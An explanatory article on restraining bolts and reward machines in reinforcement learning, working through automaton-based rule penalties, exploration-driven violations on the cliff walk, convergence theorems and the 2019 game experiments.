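# Rule violations while learning: agents trained with automaton constraints that act only through reward

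## How an automaton turns a rule into reward, and when a violation is counted

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to favour actions that earn more reward, a number it receives after acting. People who build such agents usually care about more than the task. A robot that serves drinks should serve them quickly but never hand alcohol to a minor. One way to impose a rule like that is to write it in formal logic, compile the formula into a finite-state machine (an automaton), and link the automaton to the reward. At every step, the automaton updates its record of how far the agent has kept or broken the rule, and the agent gains or loses reward accordingly.

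*Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2019) gave this arrangement its best-known form. The name comes from the device that droid owners in Star Wars use to limit what their machines can do. The film's device restrains the droid directly, whereas the reinforcement-learning version only changes the agent's reward. An agent that knows a rule only through reward can break it while learning and after any finite amount of training, and its violations can go unnoticed wherever the automaton receives wrong facts. Saying that such an agent "follows the rule" therefore means little without specifying at what point, after how much experience, and with how good a sensor.

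In a small example, a merchant walks around a map that has an ore deposit, a danger zone full of bandits, and a market. The rule is that after picking up ore, the merchant must not enter the danger zone before reaching the market. The setting simplifies the Travelling Merchant game in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024), but the rule and the numbers below are illustrations. The merchant picks up ore automatically on stepping onto the deposit. Arriving at the market gives a task reward of 100 and ends the run (an "episode").

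### What the agent learns from

The standard model of the agent's situation is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each transition. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. In the example, a state is the cell where the merchant stands, and the actions are the four compass moves.

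A policy is a way of choosing actions: for each state it gives an action, or a probability for each action. To compare policies one adds up the rewards they bring, with later rewards counting for less. This sum is the discounted return,

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a payment of 100 on the third step is worth 81 now, and the same payment on the seventh step about 53. An optimal policy has the highest expected return from every state.

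The agent knows neither the transition probabilities nor the rewards in advance, so it has to estimate. Many algorithms estimate Q-values. The Q-value of an action in a state, as Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, define it, is the expected return from taking that action now and following a given policy afterwards. Anyone who knew the Q-values of the optimal policy could act optimally just by picking the highest number in each state. Q-learning, the classic algorithm, works towards those numbers one experience at a time. After taking action a in state s, receiving r and landing in s′, the agent corrects its old estimate:

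Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′, and the learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the estimate.

Early on, the estimates are poor, and an agent that always followed them might never find a better route. It therefore needs exploration, meaning actions that its current estimates do not favour. The usual method is epsilon-greedy, in which the agent picks a random action with probability ε and otherwise picks the action with the highest estimate. The policy without the random choices is called the greedy policy.

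### From a sentence to an automaton

The rule uses three propositions, which are yes-or-no facts about the current situation: *ore* (the merchant has just picked up ore), *danger* (it is in the danger zone) and *market* (it is at the market). At each step, a detector, called a labelling function in the literature, determines which propositions are true from the state of the world. The detector may be a single line of code in a simulator, or a camera and a classifier on a real robot. Its output over a whole run is a trace, a finite sequence of sets of true propositions, with one set for each step.

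Linear temporal logic on finite traces, or LTLf, is a language for stating what such a sequence must look like. It adds operators about time to ordinary logic. □φ means that φ holds at every step, and ◇φ that it holds at some step. φ U ψ ("until") means that ψ holds sooner or later and φ holds at every step before that. φ R ψ ("release") means that ψ holds up to and including the first step at which φ holds, and right to the end if φ never does. The merchant's rule comes out as

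□( ore → (market R ¬danger) )

At every step, if the merchant picks up ore, it stays out of danger until the market releases it. A merchant who never gets to the market remains under the ban for the rest of the run. Neufeld and colleagues call a rule with this shape a maintenance obligation: a trigger, a condition to maintain, and a deadline. Negating the formula gives a description of the breach:

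◇( ore ∧ (¬market U danger) )

At some step the merchant picks up ore, and it then enters danger with no visit to the market in between.

Every LTLf formula has an equivalent deterministic automaton, which ends in one of its "final" states exactly when the trace satisfies the formula. For the breach formula three states are enough. In *free* no ban is in force. In *bound* the merchant has picked up ore and has not yet reached the market. *Broken* is the final state. The automaton starts in *free* and moves as follows, on a map where no cell counts as two of the three things at once:

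| Current state | on *ore* | on *danger* | on *market* | on none of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| free | bound | free | free | free |
| bound | bound | broken | free | bound |
| broken | broken | broken | broken | broken |

Here are two runs of four steps each, with the state of the automaton after every step.

| Step | Lawful run | Automaton | Unlawful run | Automaton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | danger | free | none | free |
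| 2 | ore | bound | ore | bound |
| 3 | none | bound | danger | broken |
| 4 | market | free | market | broken |

Both merchants visit the danger zone once, collect ore once and end at the market. Only the order differs, and with it the verdict.

### The product state and the reward formula

That difference in order is a problem for the Markov model, because entering the same danger-zone cell is harmless in one run and a violation in the other. A reward that depends only on the cell cannot express the rule, and an agent that sees only its cell cannot change its behavior based on whether it has ore.

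The remedy is to give the agent the automaton's state as an extra observation. With one automaton for each rule, the agent's own state s and the automata's current states q₁, …, qₘ form the product state (q₁, …, qₘ, s). On a map of 25 cells with the three-state automaton above, there are 75 product states, and the agent keeps separate Q-values for "beside the danger zone, free" and "beside the danger zone, bound". The agent never sees the propositions. Each additional rule multiplies the number of product states, and De Giacomo and colleagues point out that the size of a single automaton can be doubly exponential in the length of its formula. The growth seems to be milder in practice. In their 2025 sequel, *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (MORL is multi-objective reinforcement learning), Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan consider the automata manageable for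 many if not most norms, because size depends mainly on how many temporal operators a formula has and how deeply they nest.

On the product, the reward for a step is

R′ = R(s, a, s′) + Σ rᵢ, summed over every automaton i whose new state q′ᵢ is final.

R is the task reward, 100 for the market and 0 elsewhere, and rᵢ is the amount the designer has attached to rule i. The new reward depends only on the product state, the action and the next product state, so the problem is Markov again and ordinary algorithms such as Q-learning apply. This is essentially Theorem 6 of the 2019 paper.

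The sign of rᵢ depends on what the formula describes. The original bolt attaches positive rewards to formulas for desired behaviour, which works badly for conditional rules. The merchant already complies before it has touched any ore, so an automaton for the compliance formula is in a final state and gives a reward at each step, and the agent can collect more by delaying. Neufeld and colleagues observed this in their 2024 experiments, where agents got stuck in cycles to prolong the run. Robohub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025), a plain-language account by two of the researchers, gives a traffic example in which an empty pedestrian crossing satisfies the rule that cars must stop when pedestrians are present. The normative restraining bolt of Neufeld and colleagues instead uses formulas that describe breaches, such as ◇( ore ∧ (¬market U danger) ), and makes each rᵢ a penalty. Since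 the automaton cannot leave the state *broken* by itself, they also reset it after each breach, so that the agent is not penalised repeatedly for an old breach and is still penalised for a new one.

A reward machine is a finite-state machine that takes propositions as input and outputs the reward for each step, whatever language the designer first used to specify the task. A restraining bolt is a special case where the machine comes from temporal-logic formulas and its output is added to the agent's existing task reward.

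### The penalty comes after the step

Take a merchant in *bound*, on the cell just west of the danger zone, early in training. All its estimates are still zero. It tries "east". The world moves it among the bandits, the detector outputs *danger*, the automaton goes from *bound* to *broken*, and the bolt adds −30 to the reward. With α = 0.5 the Q-learning update gives

Q = 0 + 0.5 × (−30 + 0.9 × 0 − 0) = −15

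and from now on "east" looks worse than the other moves in this product state. The breach has already happened, though. It had to happen for the estimate to change, since the agent has no model from which it could work out beforehand what a step will do to the automaton.

"East" also remains available, because the product has the same actions as the original process in the definitions of both Toro Icarte and colleagues and Neufeld and colleagues. An epsilon-greedy agent with ε = 0.1 and four moves will still choose "east" on average once in every forty visits to that product state, however low its estimated value falls. Unlike shielding, a rival approach that blocks unsafe actions before the agent can execute them, a restraining bolt has no way to block an action.

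Under the standard convergence theorem, Q-learning with a table of Q-values reaches an optimal policy in the limit, provided the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. One of those combinations is moving east beside the danger zone while bound by the rule. The guarantee therefore requires infinitely many violations, even if they become ever rarer. It is also only asymptotic, so it doesn't describe the policy after, for example, a million steps. A finite-sample guarantee, which would hold with a stated probability after a stated number of steps, is harder to get. Toro Icarte and colleagues note that even the asymptotic guarantee is lost when a neural network replaces the table, as in the deep Q-network (DQN) algorithm.

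Papers differ on which step receives the penalty. In the 2019 bolt and in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026), the automaton reads the propositions of the state that the agent has just reached, so the merchant receives the penalty on arrival. The 2024 version reads the action and the propositions of the state in which the agent takes it, because many norms forbid an act, such as cutting wood, whatever its result. The agent then receives the penalty as soon as it takes a forbidden action. However, entering a forbidden place brings no penalty until the agent's next action there, and no penalty at all if the episode ends on entry. Under all of these conventions, the penalty applies to an action that the agent has already chosen.

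### Four different counts

There are at least four ways to measure how often an agent breaks the rule, and the same agent can have a low figure on one and a high figure on another.

Training violations are those the agent commits while it is still learning, including while it explores. Their number depends on how much the agent explores, how long training lasts and how quickly a penalty lowers the relevant value estimates. Two training runs can therefore produce the same policy, one that never breaks the rule, after very different numbers of violations. This difference hardly matters in a simulator, but it matters a great deal if the agent learns among real customers.

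Residual violations are those that the trained policy commits when it runs on its own after learning has stopped. They can come from states that the agent visited too rarely to estimate well, or from a network that generalises poorly. To measure them by testing, Neufeld and colleagues had 20 independently trained policies play 10,000 games of Pac-Man each and averaged the violations. A count of zero in such a test shows that violations are rare in the sampled situations, but not that they are impossible.

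An optimal policy violates a rule when doing so increases its expected return, so even perfect learning would not remove these violations. Suppose the merchant is carrying ore and reaches a fork. The short road reaches the market in three steps, the first of them through a single danger cell, and the road around takes seven. With γ = 0.9 and a penalty of r, the short road has a return of 81 − r and the long one about 53.1. If the penalty is below roughly 27.9, the optimal policy breaks the rule on every trip, and more training only makes the agent break it more reliably. At a penalty of 30 the optimal policy complies, but the long road is better by only about 2.1. If there were no road around, and the 100 at the market still outweighed the penalty, the optimal policy would go through the danger cell. When a breach survives training, more experience may help if the estimates are wrong, but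 if the penalty is too small, only a change in the reward will.

The last count is of violations that the detector misses. If the detector fails to output *danger*, the automaton stays in *bound*, the agent receives no penalty and the log records no violation, even though the merchant is among the bandits. The 2019 construction assumes that the automaton states advance correctly, and Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler concede that a ready-made labelling function would be a strong assumption in many real problems. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, find the same assumption in most work on learning reward machines from experience, although real event detection is rarely perfect. In a simulated grid this count is normally zero by construction, because the program that places the danger zone also sets the proposition.

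## The cliff walk: violations that exploration itself causes

The cliff walk is an exercise in Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*. Its violation detector makes no mistakes, and breaking the rule never increases the agent's reward. An agent that keeps breaking the rule must therefore either not have learned to avoid violations or be exploring, so the exercise is useful for studying the violations that exploration causes.

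The grid has 4 rows and 12 columns. In *Cliff Walking*, a version of the exercise in the Gymnasium library of test environments, the agent starts in the bottom left corner and the goal is in the bottom right. The ten squares between them are the cliff. Every move gives a reward of −1, except that a move into the cliff gives −100 and returns the agent to the start. The episode ends only when the agent reaches the goal. The textbook applies no discount (γ = 1) and uses epsilon-greedy exploration with ε = 0.1.

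The rule against entering the cliff is □¬cliff, and the breach formula is ◇cliff. The automaton needs two states, *intact* and *broken*. If it resets after each breach, the agent always acts in *intact*, so the product state is just the agent's square. In the reward formula, the task reward is −1 per move and the penalty is −99. The environment sends the agent back to the start after a fall, since a restraining bolt can only change reward. This return makes a fall waste moves even without a penalty, so no optimal policy enters the cliff, whatever the size of the penalty. Unlike the merchant, the agent has no incentive to take a shorter route through danger.

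### One penalty, two routes

The shortest lawful route goes up one square, right eleven times and down into the goal. It takes 13 moves, for a return of −13, and runs along the row directly above the cliff. The Q-learning agent in the textbook's experiment learns this route. An agent trained with Sarsa, a close relative of Q-learning, learns a longer route through the upper part of the grid. A route one row further from the cliff takes 15 moves, and a route along the top row takes 17.

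The two algorithms differ in one term. Q-learning corrects the estimate for the last action using the best estimate in the next state, max Q(s′, a′). Sarsa uses the estimate for the action a′ that the agent actually takes next:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Sarsa is named after the state, action, reward, next state and next action used in its updates. It is an on-policy method, which means it estimates the value of the agent's present behaviour, including its random moves. Q-learning is off-policy because it estimates the value of behaving optimally from now on, however the agent currently behaves.

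Suppose the agent moves right along the edge and lands on a square six moves from the goal. Its estimates there are −6 for right, −8 for up, −8 for left and −113 for down (100 for the fall and 13 for starting again). Q-learning corrects the previous estimate towards −1 − 6 = −7, whatever the agent does next. Sarsa's target depends on the next move. It is −7 in 37 cases out of 40, −9 in two cases and −114 in the one case where the random choice is "down", which averages about −9.8. Sarsa thus lowers the value of the edge square by nearly 3 points to account for falls that happen only because the agent sometimes moves at random, and it does the same at every square along the edge. Avoiding the edge takes only two to four extra moves.

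The textbook plots the reward per episode over 500 episodes. After a poor start, the Sarsa curve levels off at around −25 and the Q-learning curve at around −50, though both are noisy. Q-learning earns less reward even though it has learned the better route, because it keeps falling off the cliff.

More training does not close the gap. In a longer experiment that the textbook reproduces, Q-learning's average return over 100,000 episodes was the same for every learning rate, a sign that its estimates had settled long before the end. It still did worse than Expected Sarsa, a variant of Sarsa that averages over the possible next actions instead of using the one actually taken. Ordinary Sarsa came close to Expected Sarsa only at a learning rate of 0.1. At high learning rates, ordinary Sarsa's estimates diverged, and its results were worse after 100,000 episodes than after 100.

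With exploration switched off, Q-learning's greedy policy walks along the edge and Sarsa's takes the detour. Neither falls, so neither agent has any residual violations. Their violations differ only during training, so a test of the finished policies would miss the difference.

### Counting the falls

As in the merchant example, any particular move has a 0.025 chance of coming up at random. Eleven squares on the edge route have a fatal move: "right" at the start, and "down" on each of the ten squares above the cliff. Ignoring detours, the chance of at least one fall on an attempted crossing is

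1 − 0.975¹¹ ≈ 0.24

After a fall the agent tries again from the start, so the expected number of falls per episode is 0.24 / 0.76, or about 0.32, which adds 32 points of penalty. The route itself adds 13 points, and repeated stretches and harmless random moves add a few more. The total is just under 50, about where the textbook's curve lies. Over 500 episodes, exploration alone causes about 160 falls.

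The Sarsa agent still falls sometimes because the start square is next to the cliff. Every episode begins with a 2.5% chance of stepping off, so the agent would fall about 13 times in 500 episodes even if the rest of its route were safe.

Few of these falls teach the agent anything it needs. With a learning rate of 0.5 and estimates that start at zero, a single fall lowers the estimate for the fatal move to about −50, far below the alternatives. Eleven falls, one for each exposed square, would be enough to make a greedy agent avoid the cliff. It would probably need most of them, even with ε = 0, because zero is better than any true value on this grid and untried moves therefore look better than tried ones. Almost all the later falls repeat fatal moves that the agent has already tried.

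The obvious remedy is to explore less over time. The table shows the expected number of violations caused by random choices at one exposed square, for three ways of setting ε on the nth visit to that square.

| Visits to the square | ε = 0.1 throughout | ε = 1/n | ε = 1/n² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 0.41 |
| 10,000 | 250 | 2.4 | 0.41 |
| 100,000 | 2,500 | 3.0 | 0.41 |
| 1,000,000 | 25,000 | 3.6 | 0.41 |

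The middle column is a quarter of the harmonic sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows roughly like the logarithm of n. The expected number of violations reaches ten only after about 10¹⁷ visits, but it keeps growing without limit. In the last column the sum converges, so the expected total always stays below one half.

That looks like the best of the three, but it also reduces exploration. With ε = 1/n², the chance that the random choice never picks a given move at that square, however long training lasts, is 2/π, or about 64%. This is true of all four moves, because the agent cannot know in advance which of them is fatal and which might open a better route. Even ε = 1/n gives only about three random trials of each move in 100,000 visits. Three trials are plenty on a grid where every move has a fixed result, but they may be too few where results vary.

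### What the convergence theorems require

How much exploration can a designer give up before losing the guarantee that the agent learns an optimal policy? Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved the standard theorem. It applies to a finite Markov decision process with bounded rewards and a discount factor below 1, where the agent keeps its Q-values in a table. For every pair of state and action, the learning rates on successive trials must satisfy

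Σ αᵢ = ∞ and Σ αᵢ² < ∞

The first condition lets the agent correct an initial error of any size, and the second makes the effect of random noise die out. A learning rate of 1/i on the ith trial meets both, whereas a constant 0.5 fails the second. Under these conditions the Q-values converge to the optimal ones with probability 1. The first sum can be infinite only if there are infinitely many trials, which is the requirement that made the merchant's violations endless.

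The proof shows why a finite number of trials is not enough. It uses an imaginary deck with one card for each experience, stacked in order of time, and the agent's initial guesses on the bottom card. To simulate an action in some state, a player goes down the deck to the first card that records this action in this state, and replays it with a probability equal to its learning rate. Otherwise the player moves on to the next matching card, and receives the initial guess on reaching the bottom. Watkins and Dayan show that the agent's current Q-values are exactly the optimal values of this card game, and that the game approaches the real environment as matching cards accumulate. If the agent has tried an action three times at a learning rate of 0.5, one simulation in eight still ends at the initial guess, and the other seven rest on three samples.

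Watkins and Dayan acknowledge that requiring infinitely many trials is a strong condition, but add that in a random environment no method could guarantee an optimal policy under a weaker one. On the cliff grid, the condition covers moving "right" from the start and "down" from the ten edge squares, and each of those moves is a fall. (The textbook's version has no discount, so it falls slightly outside the basic theorem, but a discount factor just below 1 would bring it within the theorem without changing the best route.) The guarantee therefore requires repeated violations, as it did for the merchant, at least for an agent that learns only from its own actions in the real environment.

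The theorem also puts almost no limits on how the agent behaves during training. Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000) point out in *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* that Q-learning would converge even if the agent always moved at random. They wanted a guarantee about behaviour as well as estimates, so they defined a class of exploration schemes called "greedy in the limit with infinite exploration", in which the agent tries each action infinitely often in every state that it keeps visiting and its choices become greedy in the limit. They prove that epsilon-greedy exploration qualifies if ε = c/n on the nth visit to a state, with c between 0 and 1. The 1/n column of the table is the edge of that range and behaves in the same way. Under such a scheme, the policy that the agent follows while learning approaches the optimal one, with both Q-learning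 and Sarsa.

Sarsa needs this extra condition because it estimates the value of the policy the agent is following, exploration included. Singh and colleagues show that if ε stays fixed, Sarsa converges instead to the best policy for an agent that must keep exploring at that rate. The detour on the cliff grid is therefore not a sign of unfinished learning. Singh and colleagues give an example with three states and two actions. Without exploration, the risky action has a value of 75.8 and the cautious one 74.9. If the agent explores half the time, the cautious action has a value of 58.8 and the risky one 58.6, because the risky action leads to a state where a random choice can lose a lot of reward.

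A Sarsa agent therefore stops avoiding the cliff edge as exploration fades. On the cliff grid, an exploring agent loses roughly 10 × ε/4 × 100 = 250ε points per crossing on the ten avoidable edge squares, while the nearest detour loses it 2. Once ε drops below about 0.8%, the edge is the better route again, and Sarsa will in time lead the agent back to it. Keeping ε fixed preserves the detour, but convergence requires the learning rate to shrink to zero, so in the long run the agent goes on exploring, and occasionally falling, while learning nothing from it. Singh and colleagues themselves call this somewhat self-contradictory.

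### Ways around the requirement

The theorem requires endless data about forbidden actions, but the data can come from any source. Watkins and Dayan note that the experiences need not form a continuous sequence, so an agent can learn from scattered records. *The Asymptotic Convergence-Rate of Q-learning* allows the samples to come from simulation or from a real environment. In a simulator, the agent can fall off the cliff any number of times without harm. The policy it learns is optimal for the simulator, and carries over to the real environment only as far as the simulator is accurate.

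Recorded data has a similar limit. An agent can reuse old experiences repeatedly, but Watkins and Dayan observe that this biases it towards its particular sample. Replaying the same records forever amounts to computing the best policy for the records instead of the environment. If the log contains two falls, the agent in effect learns from two falls, and somebody had to commit those violations for the log to include them.

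Prior knowledge can remove the need for violations. The theorem extends to problems where the available actions differ from state to state, so a designer who knows where the cliff is can delete "down" from the edge squares, and the agent can then converge on the reduced problem without falling. (A designer who blocks actions is no longer using a restraining bolt, which acts only through reward.) Weaker knowledge also helps, since an agent that knows every move has a fixed result needs to make each fatal move only once.

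Toro Icarte and colleagues use this kind of knowledge in a method that splits a task into sub-policies, each trained to move the reward machine from one state to another. They leave out the sub-policies that would lead to a bad final state, so the agent does not practise the violation as a goal, but it can still commit the violation by accident. In their experiments, a sub-policy gets a bonus of 1 for reaching its target state and no extra penalty for ending up in a different one.

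The designer's last option is to accept a policy that is probably close to optimal. A finite number of trials can produce one, although that number can be very large if the harm is rare.

### When the rule depends on memory

The cliff is always forbidden, but many rules forbid something only after a certain event, or for different reasons at different stages of a task. For these rules, the product state has an additional drawback. Toro Icarte and colleagues use a grid of offices in which an agent fetches coffee and mail and must not step on the decorations. Their hardest office task, delivering both, has four machine states: the agent has nothing, only coffee, only mail, or both. Stepping on a decoration in any of these states ends the task in failure.

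A learner with a plain table treats carrying nothing, coffee, mail, or both as separate product states, so it has four estimates for the same step from the same square onto a decoration. Breaking the decoration while carrying nothing corrects only one estimate, and the learner has to break it again in each of the other three states to correct the rest. The experiments also start every Q-value at 2, which is more than the reward of 1 for a coffee delivery, so the untried step looks attractive each time. Five independent rules with two states each would give 32 combinations, and the learner might have to learn about the same step up to 32 times.

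Toro Icarte and colleagues avoid the repetition with what they call counterfactual experiences for reward machines. Suppose the agent takes action a in state s and lands in s′. The detector reports which propositions are true for this step. For every machine state ū, and not just the current one, the learner then works out which state the machine would have moved to and what reward it would have paid. It adds all the results to its experience, one for each machine state:

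(s, ū, a, reward from ū, s′, next state from ū)

In tabular Q-learning this takes two more lines of code. After one broken decoration, the learner corrects all four estimates.

The effect can be even stronger when the rule forbids a step in some machine states and allows it in others. The merchant from the first section, for example, may enter the danger zone until it picks up ore. Early in training, it stands just west of the zone in the state *free* and moves east. The move is allowed, so it brings no penalty. The learner also computes what would have happened in *bound*, where the same move leads to *broken* and a reward of −30. With a learning rate of 0.5, this lowers the estimate for "east" in *bound* from 0 to −15, the same correction that previously required an actual violation.

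The method is sound because the machine has no influence on the environment. *Adversarial Attacks to Reward Machine-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) argues that an action in a given environment state has the same possible results whatever state the machine is in. Lawful steps can therefore teach the agent about unlawful ones only where the automaton alone records the relevant history. If carrying ore slows the merchant down or attracts bandits, the load has to be part of the environment state s, or the problem is not Markov. The lawful step then belongs to the state "beside the zone, without ore", and the synthetic experience describes a merchant who has no ore but is bound by the ore rule. This experience is useless because that combination never occurs.

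Counterfactual experience can also reduce the number of violations needed for convergence. Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that the method converges to an optimal policy, on the usual condition that the agent visits every state-action pair infinitely often. Their proof applies the argument of Watkins and Dayan to the synthetic experiences, each of which has the correct transition probabilities. The argument requires infinitely many updates for every pair, and synthetic experiences can supply them. In principle, then, the merchant could explore the danger zone only while free and still learn the optimal policy. Ordinary epsilon-greedy exploration does not avoid the zone while the merchant is bound, because it picks random moves in both states. The method does not help with the cliff, because that task has only one machine state and the cliff is forbidden in it.

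Generating counterfactual experiences also requires more knowledge than a restraining bolt gives the agent. A bolted agent sees the current automaton states and receives a reward. To generate counterfactual experiences, the learner needs the full list of machine states, the transitions between them, the reward attached to each, and the propositions that held at the latest step. It does not need the environment's transition probabilities. Since the learner applies the same propositions to every machine state, a wrong proposition does more damage than it would without counterfactual experiences. If the detector misses the danger zone once, the learner records the step as harmless in every machine state.

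Counterfactual experience only works with off-policy algorithms such as Q-learning. A Sarsa update needs the agent's actual next action, and a synthetic experience has none, so a designer who wants the detour that Sarsa finds cannot simply add counterfactual experience to it. De Giacomo and colleagues used a form of Sarsa to train their agents with restraining bolts. Counterfactual experience also takes more computation, because the learner makes one update per machine state at every step instead of a single update.

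In the office grid, Toro Icarte and colleagues compared the methods over 60 runs, with ε = 0.1. The agents with counterfactual experience quickly learned to solve all four tasks optimally and were far ahead of plain Q-learning on the product. Their lead was smaller when the agents learned only the hardest task. Faster learning probably means fewer broken decorations, but the comparison measured only average reward per step.

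Reward shaping, another of their techniques, can speed up learning without reducing violations. It adds small intermediate rewards to guide the agent, calculated so that the optimal policy stays the same. In the coffee task, the agent gets 0.09 for each step before it has the coffee and 0.1 for each step after. It also gets 0.9 or 1.0 for breaking a decoration, which it is supposed to avoid, because the method requires all final states, good and bad, to have the same potential. This doesn't affect an optimal agent, since finishing the delivery is worth more. But at the start of training, an agent's estimates hardly reach beyond the next step, so the large immediate reward can encourage it to break decorations.

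## The 2019 restraining bolt experiments: what was promised and what was measured

De Giacomo and colleagues designed the restraining bolt for cases in which the agent and the bolt come from different parties and use different features of the same world. In the video game Breakout, for example, the agent's features describe its paddle and the ball, while the bolt's describe which bricks are left. The bolt contains no model of the world or of the agent. Its designer needs to know only the order of magnitude of the agent's ordinary rewards, to scale the bolt's own.

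A designer can therefore attach the same bolt to very different agents, as in the experiments. But the agent remains a black box to the designer, which limits what anyone can prove about its behaviour.

### Theorem 6 and its limits

Theorem 6 of the 2019 paper justifies learning on product states. A policy that is optimal on those states is also optimal for the original problem, in which the bolt's rewards depend on whole histories. "Optimal" here refers to the sum of the two kinds of reward, so the theorem does not require the agent to follow the rule.

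The proof begins with an imaginary agent that sees both its own state s and the full set of true propositions, ℓ. The bolt's rewards depend on this agent's whole history. An earlier result by Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi shows that adding the automaton states q removes that dependence. The final step removes ℓ, because the real agent never sees the propositions. De Giacomo and colleagues argue that the value of a situation (q, s, ℓ) cannot depend on ℓ, because the reward for a step depends only on s, a, s′ and q′, and the bolt computes q′ from q and the next propositions ℓ′, without using ℓ.

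They don't state a condition that this argument needs, which is that the present propositions don't help to predict the next ones. Propositions can do this even when they don't affect how the automaton moves. Suppose that two short roads lead from the merchant's fork to the market, and that bandits camp at the start of one of them, chosen at random before each trip. The bolt detects the camp, but the merchant observes only its own cell. If the merchant knew where the bandits were, it would always take the clear road, for a return of 81 and no violations. Without that knowledge, and with a penalty of 30, picking a short road blindly brings 81 − 15 = 66 on average, while the seven-step road around both brings about 53.1. The optimal policy on product states therefore breaks the rule on half of its trips, although every trip has a short lawful road.

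The proof applies if the agent's state and the automaton states together contain everything that helps to predict the next step. Breakout does not quite meet this condition, because the ball bounces off individual bricks, which the agent does not see and the automaton need not record individually. The agents in the experiments still learned the game, so learning can succeed where the proof does not strictly apply.

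Even where the theorem applies, it describes only the optimal policy, which an agent reaches at best in the limit and which may itself break the rule. De Giacomo and colleagues do not restrict what a formula may demand, so a designer can ask for something impossible, a problem they acknowledge with the remark "You can't teach pigs to fly". Their bolt gives positive rewards when a formula is satisfied. An impossible formula never earns that reward, so the optimal policy is the same as it would be without the bolt.

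Breaking a rule can also be optimal when the agent could have kept it. Suppose an agent earns 100 for finishing a task, which takes 200 steps if it ignores the rule and 500 if it obeys. With a discount factor of 0.999, which the experiments use, the unlawful finish has a return of 81.9 and the lawful one 60.7. Obedience becomes optimal only if the bolt adds more than about 35 to the reward for a lawful finish. De Giacomo and colleagues treat the scale of the bolt's rewards as outside the scope of their paper, but in this example it determines whether the optimal policy obeys the rule.

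### How the agents trained

The experiments combine a simulator, the bolt and the learning agent. After every action the simulator sends its new state to the other two, and the bolt sends the agent the automaton state and any reward. All the agents use n-step Sarsa, a version of Sarsa that looks n steps ahead before it corrects an estimate. With n = 100, as in the experiments, the target for the correction is

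r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ⁹⁹r₉₉ + γ¹⁰⁰ Q(s₁₀₀, a₁₀₀)

where the rewards are those the agent actually received over the next hundred steps. This suits rules that bring a reward only after a long lawful sequence, because a single success corrects the estimates for up to a hundred choices before it. With ε = 0.2, however, about 20 of those hundred choices are random. If one of them breaks the rule, the agent also lowers its estimates for the sensible choices that came earlier.

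De Giacomo and colleagues report that the trend of their results is not sensitive to these settings. But with a fixed ε, as in the cliff task, Sarsa is not guaranteed to converge to the optimal policy of Theorem 6. They describe the policies they found as generally not optimal.

An episode ends, and the simulator resets, when the automaton reaches either a state in which the formula is satisfied or a failure state, from which the agent can no longer satisfy any formula. It also ends when the agent reaches its action limit.

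Resetting at failure states saves the time an agent would otherwise spend on episodes it has already failed, and it limits each episode to one irreparable violation. It also penalizes a violation more heavily than the reward formula does, since the agent loses all the reward it could still have earned. In the 200-step shortcut example, an agent whose episode ends at the violation never collects the 100 for finishing, so the lawful route is better even if the bolt adds no reward.

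During training, every irreparable violation thus ends the episode, which is rarely true outside a simulator. A real party continues after a robot serves the wrong guest, but the robot has never had to choose an action in that situation. If it keeps its Q-values in a table, the values for states after a failure are still the ones it started with.

Resetting at success also works badly for a pure prohibition such as □¬cliff. A trace satisfies it from the first step, so the episode would end before the agent had learned anything. The resets suit rules that include something to complete. For other cases, De Giacomo and colleagues provide a proposition, *Done*, which becomes true when the world reaches a final configuration. A designer could then write □¬cliff ∧ ◇Done, which holds only once the agent has reached the end without falling.

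The bolt also adds shaping rewards for progress through the automaton. De Giacomo and colleagues omit the details for lack of space, so one cannot tell from the paper alone whether this shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

### Four games and their scores

In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to keep a ball in play and knock out bricks with it. The bolt adds the rule that the agent must clear each column of bricks before it finishes clearing any column further right. One agent can only move sideways, and another can also fire straight up at the bricks. Both learned to follow the rule under the same bolt, with different policies.

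Sapientino is an educational game in which children program a small robot to visit coloured cells on a 5 by 7 grid. The grid has three cells of each of seven colours, and the robot announces every visit with a "bip". The agent knows only its position and heading, so without a bolt it can learn to move around but not to match colours. One bolt requires the agent to visit at least two cells of every colour, with the colours in a fixed order, and a stricter one requires all three.

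In the cocktail party experiment, a robot has the locations of the drinks, snacks and guests, but it cannot tell the guests apart or record who has received what. Without a restraining bolt, it learns to bring one item to anybody by the shortest path. The bolt requires it to serve exactly one drink and one snack to every person and no alcohol to minors. The simulated party has two guests, so serving everyone takes four deliveries. The robot learned a policy that satisfies the rule after about one minute of simulation.

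*Restraining bolts for Reinforcement Learning agents* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2020), a short version of the same work, also reports results from a game modelled on Minecraft. The agent has ten tasks, each a sequence of fetching resources and using tools.

| Game | Agent | Training time | Full score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, 4 × 6 bricks | moves and fires | 5 minutes | all columns, in order |
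| Breakout, 4 × 5 bricks | moves only | 1 hour | all columns, in order |
| Sapientino, two cells per colour | moves in four directions | 3 minutes | 14 visits |
| Sapientino, three cells per colour | drives and turns | 1 hour | 21 visits |
| Cocktail party | serving robot | 3 minutes | 4 deliveries |
| Minecraft-like game | moves in four directions | 5 minutes | 10 tasks |
| Minecraft-like game | drives and turns | 15 minutes | 10 tasks |

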